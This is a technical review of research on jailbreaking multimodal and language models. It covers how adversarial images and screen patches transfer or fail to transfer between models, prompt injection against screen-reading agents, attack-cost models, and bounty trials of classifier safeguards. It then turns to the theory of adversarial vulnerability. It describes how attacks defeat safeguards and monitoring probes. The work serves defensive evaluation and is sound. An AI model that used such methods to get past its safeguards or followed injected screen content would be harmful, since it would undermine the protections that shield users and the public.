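The researchers first made images to attack 30 models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was made for, and safety training made little difference to how long this took. None worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers then made images for three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one.

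Images made to attack one model worked on others only when the models were nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked one of four models that had started from the same weights. The other three had been trained on extra data, and their harmfulness scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the attacked model's score reached about 87.5%. An image also lost much of its effect as the model it was made for continued training. After two more passes through the same data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% expected without an attack.

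Images optimized to jailbreak eight close relatives of a target model at once transferred strongly to every target but one. None transferred to the target that had gone through an extra training stage, which trained only the projector and kept the language model fixed.

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that transferable image jailbreaks exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and said that a different way of making the images might have given very different results.

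### Possible reasons for the failure

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that jailbreak images transfer poorly to other models because a picture gives the attacker too much freedom. Twenty tokens of text allow about 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, while a picture of the size they used allows nearly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. An attack can therefore find a picture that exploits peculiarities of the models it was made for, even eight at once. But freedom alone can't explain the poor transfer, because attacks on image classifiers often transfer even though the usual ImageNet budget allows more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ different changes to a 224 × 224 picture.

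Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed that what matters is where in the model an attack acts. Suppose a network first turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and then computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network gives the same output as the first for every input but stores its activations in rotated coordinates. Any change to the input x affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. Adding δ directly to the activations changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between them. If Q is random and δ is the most damaging change for the first network, its effect on the second is typically only about 1/√H as large, where H is the number of activations. For H = 4,096 that is 1.6%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction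 as the right one.

They found the same difference in trained networks. Ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points shared most of their weaknesses to pixel changes, when those changes were allowed to be much larger than the usual limit. Changes made directly to the classifiers' internal numbers hardly transferred between them. In language models, lists of numbers inserted in place of tokens didn't transfer between independently developed models, but often did between 13 versions of one model whose internal numbers were closely aligned.

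On this account, a picture acts on a multimodal model more like a change to its internal numbers than like ordinary input, because each model's projector translates pictures in its own way. Gupta and colleagues had some direct evidence for this. Text strings made for two multimodal models succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of 14 others, though some models resisted completely. Attacks that bypassed the projector and altered the numbers it passes to the language model also transferred. The account also fits the finding that nothing transferred to the model with the extra stage of projector training.

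The analogy is loose, however. Every model receives the same pixels, so an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between two models that gave the same answers to all pictures. The failed transfers therefore show that these models respond differently to adversarial pictures, even if they respond similarly to ordinary ones. The projector is a plausible source of the difference, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that their mathematical model is too simple to represent real networks and that they tested only models with a separate projector. They cited another 2024 study that found no transfer between models without a separate projector.

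### Newer attacks and closed models

Later papers also report that simple image jailbreaks transfer poorly. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) write that open multimodal models are easier to manipulate with simple image attacks than with sophisticated text attacks, but that these image attacks rarely transfer to other models, including closed ones, whose weights are secret. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), such attacks rarely transfer even between versions of the same model that different developers have fine-tuned.

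Both papers then present attacks that transfer better. The attack in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* succeeded more than 86.5% of the time across fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, including some with extra safety training, but it also manipulates the text. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, claim strong transfer between different models. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 38% to 53% on Google's Gemini, a closed model, compared with less than 5% for a basic attack, though it's unclear how much of that success came from the image.

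These results make it unlikely that multimodal models have a general resistance to transfer. They fit Schaeffer and colleagues' warning that their own failures to transfer attacks might reflect the attacks they used. But a successful transfer to a closely related model is little evidence about unrelated models, and when an attack changes both image and text, its success isn't evidence about images alone.

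### Agents that read screens

Some multimodal models operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type. The user is usually innocent, and the attacker controls only part of the screen, such as a picture on a web page. The attacker wants the model to abandon the user's instructions, so the attack is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found that altered patches of the screen could make such agents take harmful actions. Patches made for a single screenshot failed on all others, but those made for many screenshots worked on new screens and new requests at least 75% of the time on average. One patch made for three related models worked at least nine times in ten on each of them, but didn't transfer effectively to the base version of one of the three, which hadn't yet been trained to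 follow instructions.

An attack that changes what a model writes may still have no effect on the computer. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 600 cases on five open models. The models produced the attacker's chosen text in 84.5% of cases, the agent software recognized it as an action in 47.0%, and the intended effect occurred in 20.3%. The researchers tested each adversarial patch only on the model it was made for, so these figures don't measure transfer to other models.

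Pictures that contain readable instructions exploit a different weakness. The model reads the words correctly, as a person would, but wrongly follows them. The attack needs no gradients or carefully chosen pixels, and it can work on many models because they can all read. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found that deceptive web pages that had fooled one agent could also fool others without changes. The transfer of readable instructions is therefore not evidence that small perturbations transfer between models.

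### How much the type of input explains

MiniGPT-4 gives the cleanest comparison between picture and text attacks, because its language model has the same weights as Vicuna. Picture attacks took less computation than text attacks, and they were more successful when there was no limit on the picture. This supports the view that a continuous, high-dimensional input makes a model easier to attack. An attacker can give the language model a wider range of inputs through pictures than through text, and can use gradients to find the harmful ones more easily. The test problems whose solutions were already known suggest that poor search accounted for part of the gap. Qi and colleagues accepted that better text attacks might narrow it.

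Training may also contribute. Schaeffer and colleagues note that developers can accidentally remove a language model's safety training when they adapt it to accept pictures. That can't explain the results for MiniGPT-4, whose developers left the language model unchanged, but it could explain some of the other results.

None of these experiments supports the existence claim. When the harmful request is typed and the picture is irrelevant, a developer could first send only the text to a text-only language model, and refuse whenever that model refuses. No change to the picture could then turn a refusal into an answer. This system would still have all the text-only model's weaknesses, and wouldn't help with requests whose meaning depends on the picture, but it shows that the extra vulnerability to pictures in the first demonstrations was avoidable. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a similar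 check for agents, in which a separate program receives only the user's request and the proposed action.

Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every model they attacked directly, but the pictures that worked differed from model to model, which limits the claim that models share a weakness. If every capable multimodal model had to depend on the same fragile patterns, a picture that reversed those patterns should have worked on all of them. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore give some protection against simple image attacks, though less if the developer built the model from an open one that attackers can study.

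## Attack cost as a measure of safeguards

Most theorems about jailbreaks concern only whether a harmful prompt exists. A company that sells access to a model also has to consider what it costs to find such a prompt, how often the finder can reuse it, and whether the result is worth that cost. One successful attack proves that a harmful prompt exists, but the cost of finding one can still rise afterward, so researchers can use cost to compare safeguards that have all failed at least once.

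### What one success costs

Suppose one in 10,000 of an attacker's tries succeeds, and the developer detects every failed try and closes each account after ten of them. The attacker would then need, on average, about 10,000 tries and 1,000 accounts.

More generally, let p be the chance that a try succeeds, c the cost of a try, a the cost of an account and k the number of flagged tries an account survives. When p is small, the expected cost of the first success is about

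F = (c + a/k)/p

If a try costs 5 cents and an account costs $5, F is $5,500, of which $5,000 is for accounts. Closing accounts after the first flagged try would raise F to $50,500 without making the model harder to fool. But if the system wrongly flagged one harmless request in 2,000, many regular users would lose their accounts.

F is an average for one persistent attacker. If 1,000 people make ten tries each, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and no attacker loses more than one account. A safeguard that is expensive for one attacker to defeat can therefore still fail when many people each make a few tries.

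Reuse matters as much as the first success. A universal jailbreak is one approach that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. If people use it m times, at a further cost of r each time, the average cost per answer is

F/m + r

If the jailbreak yields m = 1,000 answers, the $5,500 adds only $5.50 to the cost of each. Publishing the jailbreak increases m, and a developer who notices and blocks it early keeps m small. The attack pays only if an answer is worth more than the average cost per answer.

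### Minutes and hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the effort an attack takes in hours of expert work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse. On the later one, finding a jailbreak that worked about as well took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

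The expert used a publicly known weakness to attack the first model in 10 minutes, while the second model required a new attack, which took 7 hours. In the cost model, the first time is close to r, the cost of reusing someone else's discovery, and the second is an estimate of F. The comparison shows that the known attack was no longer enough, but it doesn't show that discovery became 40 times harder.

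AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Davies, who leads this work, compared attack times in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Models with public weights are much harder to protect, because anyone can cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't control.

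Davies said some researchers had expected models to resist jailbreaks once they were intelligent enough to understand what was going on. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences.

The comparison within one model supports this conclusion better than the correlation does. A model's general capability is the same whichever topic the attacker chooses, so it can't explain why attacks seeking biological misuse took 30 times as long as attacks seeking other harms. Companies have concentrated their defences on biology. The topic may also be easier to defend, as AISI notes, because blocking requests with few harmless uses inconveniences fewer people.

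### Classifiers that watch the conversation

The best-documented of these defences comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of rules, or constitution, describing permitted and forbidden content. They had a language model generate examples of both in many languages and styles, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

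To test an early version, the researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got six questions answered in full detail, counting all of that person's reports together. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

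This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. Compared with the model alone, an improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic and used 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, up from 14%. But the participants had not attacked this version, and a fixed set of attempts is an easier test than people who adapt.

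Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same project, describes a public trial in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total attacking a version of the system designed to block chemical-weapons questions. It held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The four received $55,000 in total.

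Anthropic says the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. In the cost model, the first difference lowers F and the second raises m.

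In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system so that a classifier judges each answer together with the prompt that produced it. To save computation, they first screen each exchange with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as it writes, using weights learned from examples. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's smoothed score is high, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe. About 5.5% of ordinary traffic reached this second stage. The theorem of Ball and colleagues about filters that use little computation doesn't obviously cover such a probe, because it can use the results of the model's own computation.

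The table compares four designs. A high-risk break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal break got it to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
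| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The four universal jailbreaks in the first row took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' own estimates, and the one in the second row took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours. The zero in the third row covers only the paid programme. Outside it, experts found universal jailbreaks for that design with substantial effort and automated tools.

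The final design had the lowest rate of breaks, but that rate is based on a single break. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of improvement, since the first design's rate would have produced only 1.1 on average in that many attempts. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed during the programme.

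The benefit to the developer is clearer. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final design on a month of real traffic, where it would have refused one request in 2,000 and used about 1/29 as much computation as the first design. This matters for robustness too, because a company is more likely to leave a safeguard on if it uses little computation and rarely bothers users.

### Newer figures on cyberattacks

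AISI's tests of later models show less progress against requests for help with cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. OpenAI's stated aim is to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for them automatically. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best attack found, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, it solved 10.0% under the same attack, and after further fixes it solved none, though that result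 covers only this attack.

AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones. Its testers could see the classifiers' decisions as they worked, which ordinary attackers cannot, so an outsider would probably need longer. "Within hours" is too vague to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5, but it does not suggest another 40-fold increase. OpenAI said that the new safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and acknowledged that they could also get in the way of harmless work.

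In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. An attacker can try again, so a refusal rate says little until someone takes repeated tries into account. If every try were independent, the chance that a model refused all of n tries would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

For ten tries, this gives 41% for Astra and 0.5% for Sol. An attacker would need an average of about 12 tries for one success against Astra and 2.4 against Sol. Astra is clearly better on this measure, but 12 tries is few if nothing else stops the attacker.

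OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that counts attempts directly. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. The simulated attackers adapt to its answers, so the attempts are not independent. Astra did better than earlier models. The test leaves out the classifiers and other protections used with the deployed model, so it measures only part of the attack cost. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. In the cost model, p would then fall as an attacker's failed attempts added up.

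### What hours of work leave out

Davies called time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". The 40-fold increase comes from two models and one team of specialists. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, while a well-funded group might be faster. The time also depends on luck. If a search were equally likely to succeed in every hour, a single success after 7 hours would be consistent with a true average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. More teams would have to attack the same model independently to narrow that range.

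Discovery time is also a poor guide to how much effort the next person needs to repeat the attack. The 10-minute result shows how little time an attack can take once somebody has published it. Automation can also reduce the cost of discovery. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program replaces an expert, hours of human work no longer measure F, and the price of computing, attempts and accounts matters more. The developer can still make such an attack expensive by detecting and closing the attacker's accounts, provided it recognizes the failed attempts.

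Some jailbreaks used to have another drawback for attackers, because they made the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

This loss shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of questions about biology and other sciences. On average, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible before answering. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

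These were multiple-choice questions, and jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% on a task that required a series of actions. But the best automated attack on GPT-5.6 barely reduced its performance on cybersecurity tasks that also took many steps, so long tasks don't guarantee a large loss. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

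### When a higher cost is enough

Raising the cost of an attack works best against people who want a profit. A fraudster who hopes to make $1,000 won't knowingly spend $5,500 on a jailbreak. The cost only has to exceed that of getting the same help elsewhere. Once a freely available model gives equally good help, though, protecting the closed model further does little to stop anyone.

A higher attack cost can also help when the harm takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the success rate of their best participant, and otherwise gets partial information. If a process required detailed answers at all ten steps, the attacker's chance of completing it would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because it works on nearly every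 step, which is why both Anthropic and AISI concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

Sometimes defenders need only a delay. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that models have a dangerous ability and malicious users being able to get it easily. For example, software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses that a new model can find. The buffer may be short. AISI cites estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, and once an open model has the ability, safeguards on closed models no longer delay access to it.

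Stopping most attackers is a large gain when the harm is one that society can absorb. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and safeguards stop 99% of them. If they all intended fraud, ten frauds would be far better than a thousand. But if they intended to release a dangerous pathogen, even one success could be a catastrophe. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the safeguards would have to limit each person's chance to about one in 100,000. No trial of the size described here could establish that. When none of 183 participants finds a universal jailbreak, the true success rate per person could still be as high as 1.6%, at 95% confidence.

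## Evidence that could separate inherent from contingent vulnerability

The share of inputs that a network gets wrong under attack, its robust error, is the sum of two parts:

robust error = minimum for any classifier + gap

The inherent part of a network's robust error is the smallest robust error that any classifier could have on the same data at the same perturbation budget. The rest is contingent, because it comes from the particular network. Breaking a defence raises the estimate of the total robust error but doesn't show how much of it is inherent.

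Each failed defence is only weak evidence that vulnerability is inherent, because good defences would be hard to find even if it were contingent. Suppose a new defence is certain to fail if vulnerability is inherent and has a 95% chance of failing if it is contingent. One failure then multiplies the odds that vulnerability is inherent by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Thirty independent failures would multiply them by 4.7, but the real factor is smaller because so many defences failed for similar reasons. Researchers can learn more by calculating the minimum possible vulnerability and comparing it with that of the best trained network, by changing the model while keeping the data fixed, or by adding dimensions while keeping the content fixed.

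### A limit that covers every classifier

If an attacker can turn a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 into the same picture, no classifier can get both right under attack, because it has to give that picture a single label. With an ℓ2 budget of β, the attacker can merge any two pictures at most 2β apart by moving both to the midpoint.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this fact to calculate the minimum robust error for two equally common classes. They paired as many mergeable pictures from opposite classes as possible, using each picture at most once. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair. If each class has 2,000 pictures and 200 pairs are possible, the minimum robust error is 200/4,000, or 5%. They proved that some classifier achieves this minimum.

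Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, moving a picture onto one from the other class costs 0 if the attacker can merge the two and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

minimum robust error = (1 − C)/2

In the example, 1,800 of the 2,000 moves cost 1, so C is 0.9. This version also covers continuous distributions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives limits from optimal transport, including some based on the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

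For the two clouds of points that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the minimum has a simple formula. If every entry of θ has size 1 and ε is at most 1, it is

1 − Φ((1 − ε)√d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. With d = 3,072, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, the minimum is less than one in 10¹⁵. A classifier trained on one example gets about half of its inputs wrong at this budget, so practically all of its vulnerability is contingent. At ε = 0.9 the minimum is 13%. At ε = 1 the attacker can erase the difference between the classes, which makes it 50%, and vulnerability is then entirely inherent.

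Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated minimum errors for real pictures. They used classes 3 and 7 from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with 2,000 training pictures per class. They compared each minimum with the error of an adversarially trained network under attack on the same pictures. At larger budgets the networks' error was above the minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped working altogether beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

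But it took a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Training therefore failed soonest where the classes were farthest apart, the opposite of what one would expect if the inherent minimum were the main obstacle. A shortage of data is also an unlikely explanation, because the test pictures came from the training sets.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, these pairs of classes were so well separated that the limits were of little interest. The distances Yang and colleagues measured imply the same for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Apart from a few excluded images, the closest training images from different classes are more than three times as far apart as the maximum distance at which an attacker with the usual budget could make them identical. The minimum robust error on those images is therefore about zero.

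A minimum calculated from a sample is, on average, no higher than the true minimum, because a classifier can fit the particular pictures in the sample. The test is therefore biased towards the contingent explanation, and a low result can't prove that a robust classifier exists for all photographs.

With more than two classes, the limit on accuracy depends on which larger groups of examples an attacker can make identical, as well as which pairs. Suppose the data consist of three equally common pictures, each from a different class. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, no classifier can be right more than a third of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) accounted for such groups in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class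 Classification with a Test-time Attacker* and found that adversarially trained networks fell much further short of the limit than in two-class experiments.

### Changing the model and adding dimensions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assumed that natural data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, like a sheet of paper in a room. They attributed adversarial examples to the space just off this surface, where training does little to constrain the classifier's answers but an attacker can still place inputs. The number of independent directions that lead off the surface is its *codimension*, which is 1 for the sheet of paper and could be thousands for photographs.

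In one of their experiments, the two classes were concentric circles of radius 1 and 3. They added dimensions in which every training point had the value zero. A classifier could ignore these dimensions because they contained no information, so the minimum robust error stayed the same. Yet ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the number of added dimensions grew.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, had nearly perfect accuracy on the same attacked points. Moving a point along one of the added dimensions increases its squared distance to every training point by the same amount, so its closest training point doesn't change. The networks and the nearest-neighbour classifier had the same data, so the networks' vulnerability was contingent.

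Adversarial training did not fully solve the problem. In another experiment, the classes were two parallel flat squares a distance of 2 apart, so a robust classifier could withstand any change smaller than 1. With 450 training points, smaller changes still fooled adversarially trained networks, and the change needed to fool them shrank as the codimension grew. With 6,498 points, the networks were more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 450.

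Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explained the difference with a theorem about methods that guarantee correct answers only within a fixed distance of each training point. In their example with flat classes of dimension k, such a method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as nearest neighbour, which is 1,024 times as many when k is 20. This is a worst case, because a real network may also answer correctly farther from its training points.

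Attacks on the circles also pointed almost straight off them. The clearer evidence comes from codimension 10, where 97% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with about 41% of random directions. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but in that many dimensions nearly all random directions would be that close too.

The evidence from MNIST is weaker. Nearest neighbour kept 78% accuracy on attacked digits that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero, but the attack had targeted the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled it but not the network. The two models therefore have different weaknesses, and neither comparison shows which is more robust.

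The "dimpled manifold model", which Shamir and colleagues proposed in 2021, also attributes vulnerability to the shape of the decision boundary. For photographs, changing the resolution is the closest equivalent to adding empty dimensions. The study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suggests that the trained networks, rather than the number of pixels, caused much of the loss of robustness.

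### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to networks behaving too much like linear models, in which thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. Changing only the model tests this idea directly, and the result depends on the data. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that when the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the most robust classifier is linear. But in Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model of data, adding a nonlinear rounding step makes a classifier more robust, although a similar step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

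Adversarial training can make a network much more robust without changing its design. Nearly linear parts alone therefore don't make a network vulnerable, although training may change how linear the whole network is.

### Features that share dimensions

A layer of a network represents an input as a list of m numbers. Researchers often assume that it stores each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the m-dimensional space of such lists. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a layer that stores more than m features must let some of them overlap. Storing features this way is called superposition. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j, with length 1, and aⱼ is how strongly the feature is present, then reading feature j gives

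aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other features i

The sum is interference, which is small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent. But suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by only 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target's reading, although none of the real features has changed much.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small artificial networks introduced by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. Each network compressed 100 input features into 20 numbers, then reconstructed the features from them as closely as it could. Networks store more features when few are present at once, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying each feature's chance of being present from 100% down to 10%. Because the task had no classes, an attack meant changing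 the input by 10% of its average size to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the network's known structure. The one exception was a dip when networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis then intervened on robustness instead, using adversarial training. This reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

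The first of these interventions changed the data as well as the model, because it used inputs with fewer features present. Gorton and Lewis argued that this change in the data should have weakened the attacks, so the results would understate the effect. The adversarially trained networks give some independent support, since their superposition changed while the original data stayed the same.

For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. Because nobody can count the features in such a network directly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity by combining a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition. In the last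 stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 of the learned directions on average, compared with 351 for images altered by a strong attack and 128 for images altered by a weaker, single-step attack.

The researchers had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 while keeping everything else the same, so this experiment tests only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition causes adversarial examples.

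### Interference in image classifiers

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) described experiments on a classification task. The network received several numbers as evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. The network had to compress this evidence into m numbers. The researchers could recalculate the correct class after every attack, so they never mistook a real change of class for a successful attack.

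They derived the most effective attack from the network's weights. If W turns the input into the m numbers, and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads classes a and b, the best way to push an input from b towards a is a change proportional to

Wᵀ(w_a − w_b)

A standard gradient method found attacks whose cosine similarity to this direction was 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When m equalled k, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

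Results on the same task may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer of m numbers before the final step of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. They tested how well overlap between the classes' directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when m was 2 and 0.16 when m was 10, enough for every class to have its own dimension. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as m rose from 20 to 100. Without a narrow layer, penalizing large weights during training could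 reduce the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

In their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 transformers' adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly constant as the narrow layer changed. If overlap between class directions were the main cause of vulnerability, networks with much less overlap should have been more robust. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

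Shi and colleagues also warn against treating an autoencoder's error as a measure of superposition, because other differences between networks might affect that error. They cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features in a different way. As networks became more robust, this number tended to grow on simple tasks when the network had spare capacity, and to shrink on complex tasks or in small networks.

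Gorton and Lewis suggest that if superposition is a primary cause, the trade-off between robustness and capacity is "fundamental and unavoidable". That would hold for a network of fixed size, but a wider network could store the same features without overlap. Vulnerability from superposition would therefore be contingent, and model size would be the obstacle to removing it.

### What each account predicts

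The predictions in the table follow from the simplest reading of each account. The predictions for larger models and more data assume the training method stays the same.

| Account | Larger model | More data | Higher resolution, same content | Different training | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes too spread out | No gain beyond the limit | No gain beyond the limit | Worse per pixel unless class density rises to compensate | No gain beyond the limit | Real classes appear far too dense for the theorem to apply |
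| Too little data | Little gain | Gain | More data needed | Gain only from better built-in assumptions | More real pictures helped, but so did pictures generated from the original data |
| Too little computation or model size | Gain | Gain, if computation also grows | More computation or weights needed | Gain if more efficient | Larger networks gained a few points with adversarial training |
| Non-robust features | No gain | No gain | Possibly more brittle patterns | Gain if it penalizes them | Extra data with ordinary training left robust accuracy at 0% |
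| Too much linearity | No gain | Little gain | Worse at a fixed ℓ∞ budget | Gain if the network becomes less linear | Rounding helped on digits but not on CIFAR-10 |
| Unconstrained boundary off the manifold | Little gain | Slow gain | Worse | Gain if it constrains nearby points | Khoury and Hadfield-Menell confirmed this on artificial data |
| Superposition | Gain if the number of features stays fixed | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Gain if interference falls | Strong effects in toy models, but wider final layers did not make transformers robust |

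Researchers can't use the success of adversarial training to choose between most of these accounts, because nearly all of them allow a different training method to help. Making ordinary networks wider would be a better test of whether superposition or non-robust features explain the vulnerability, provided that researchers could check whether the wider networks store more features.

### Results that would change minds

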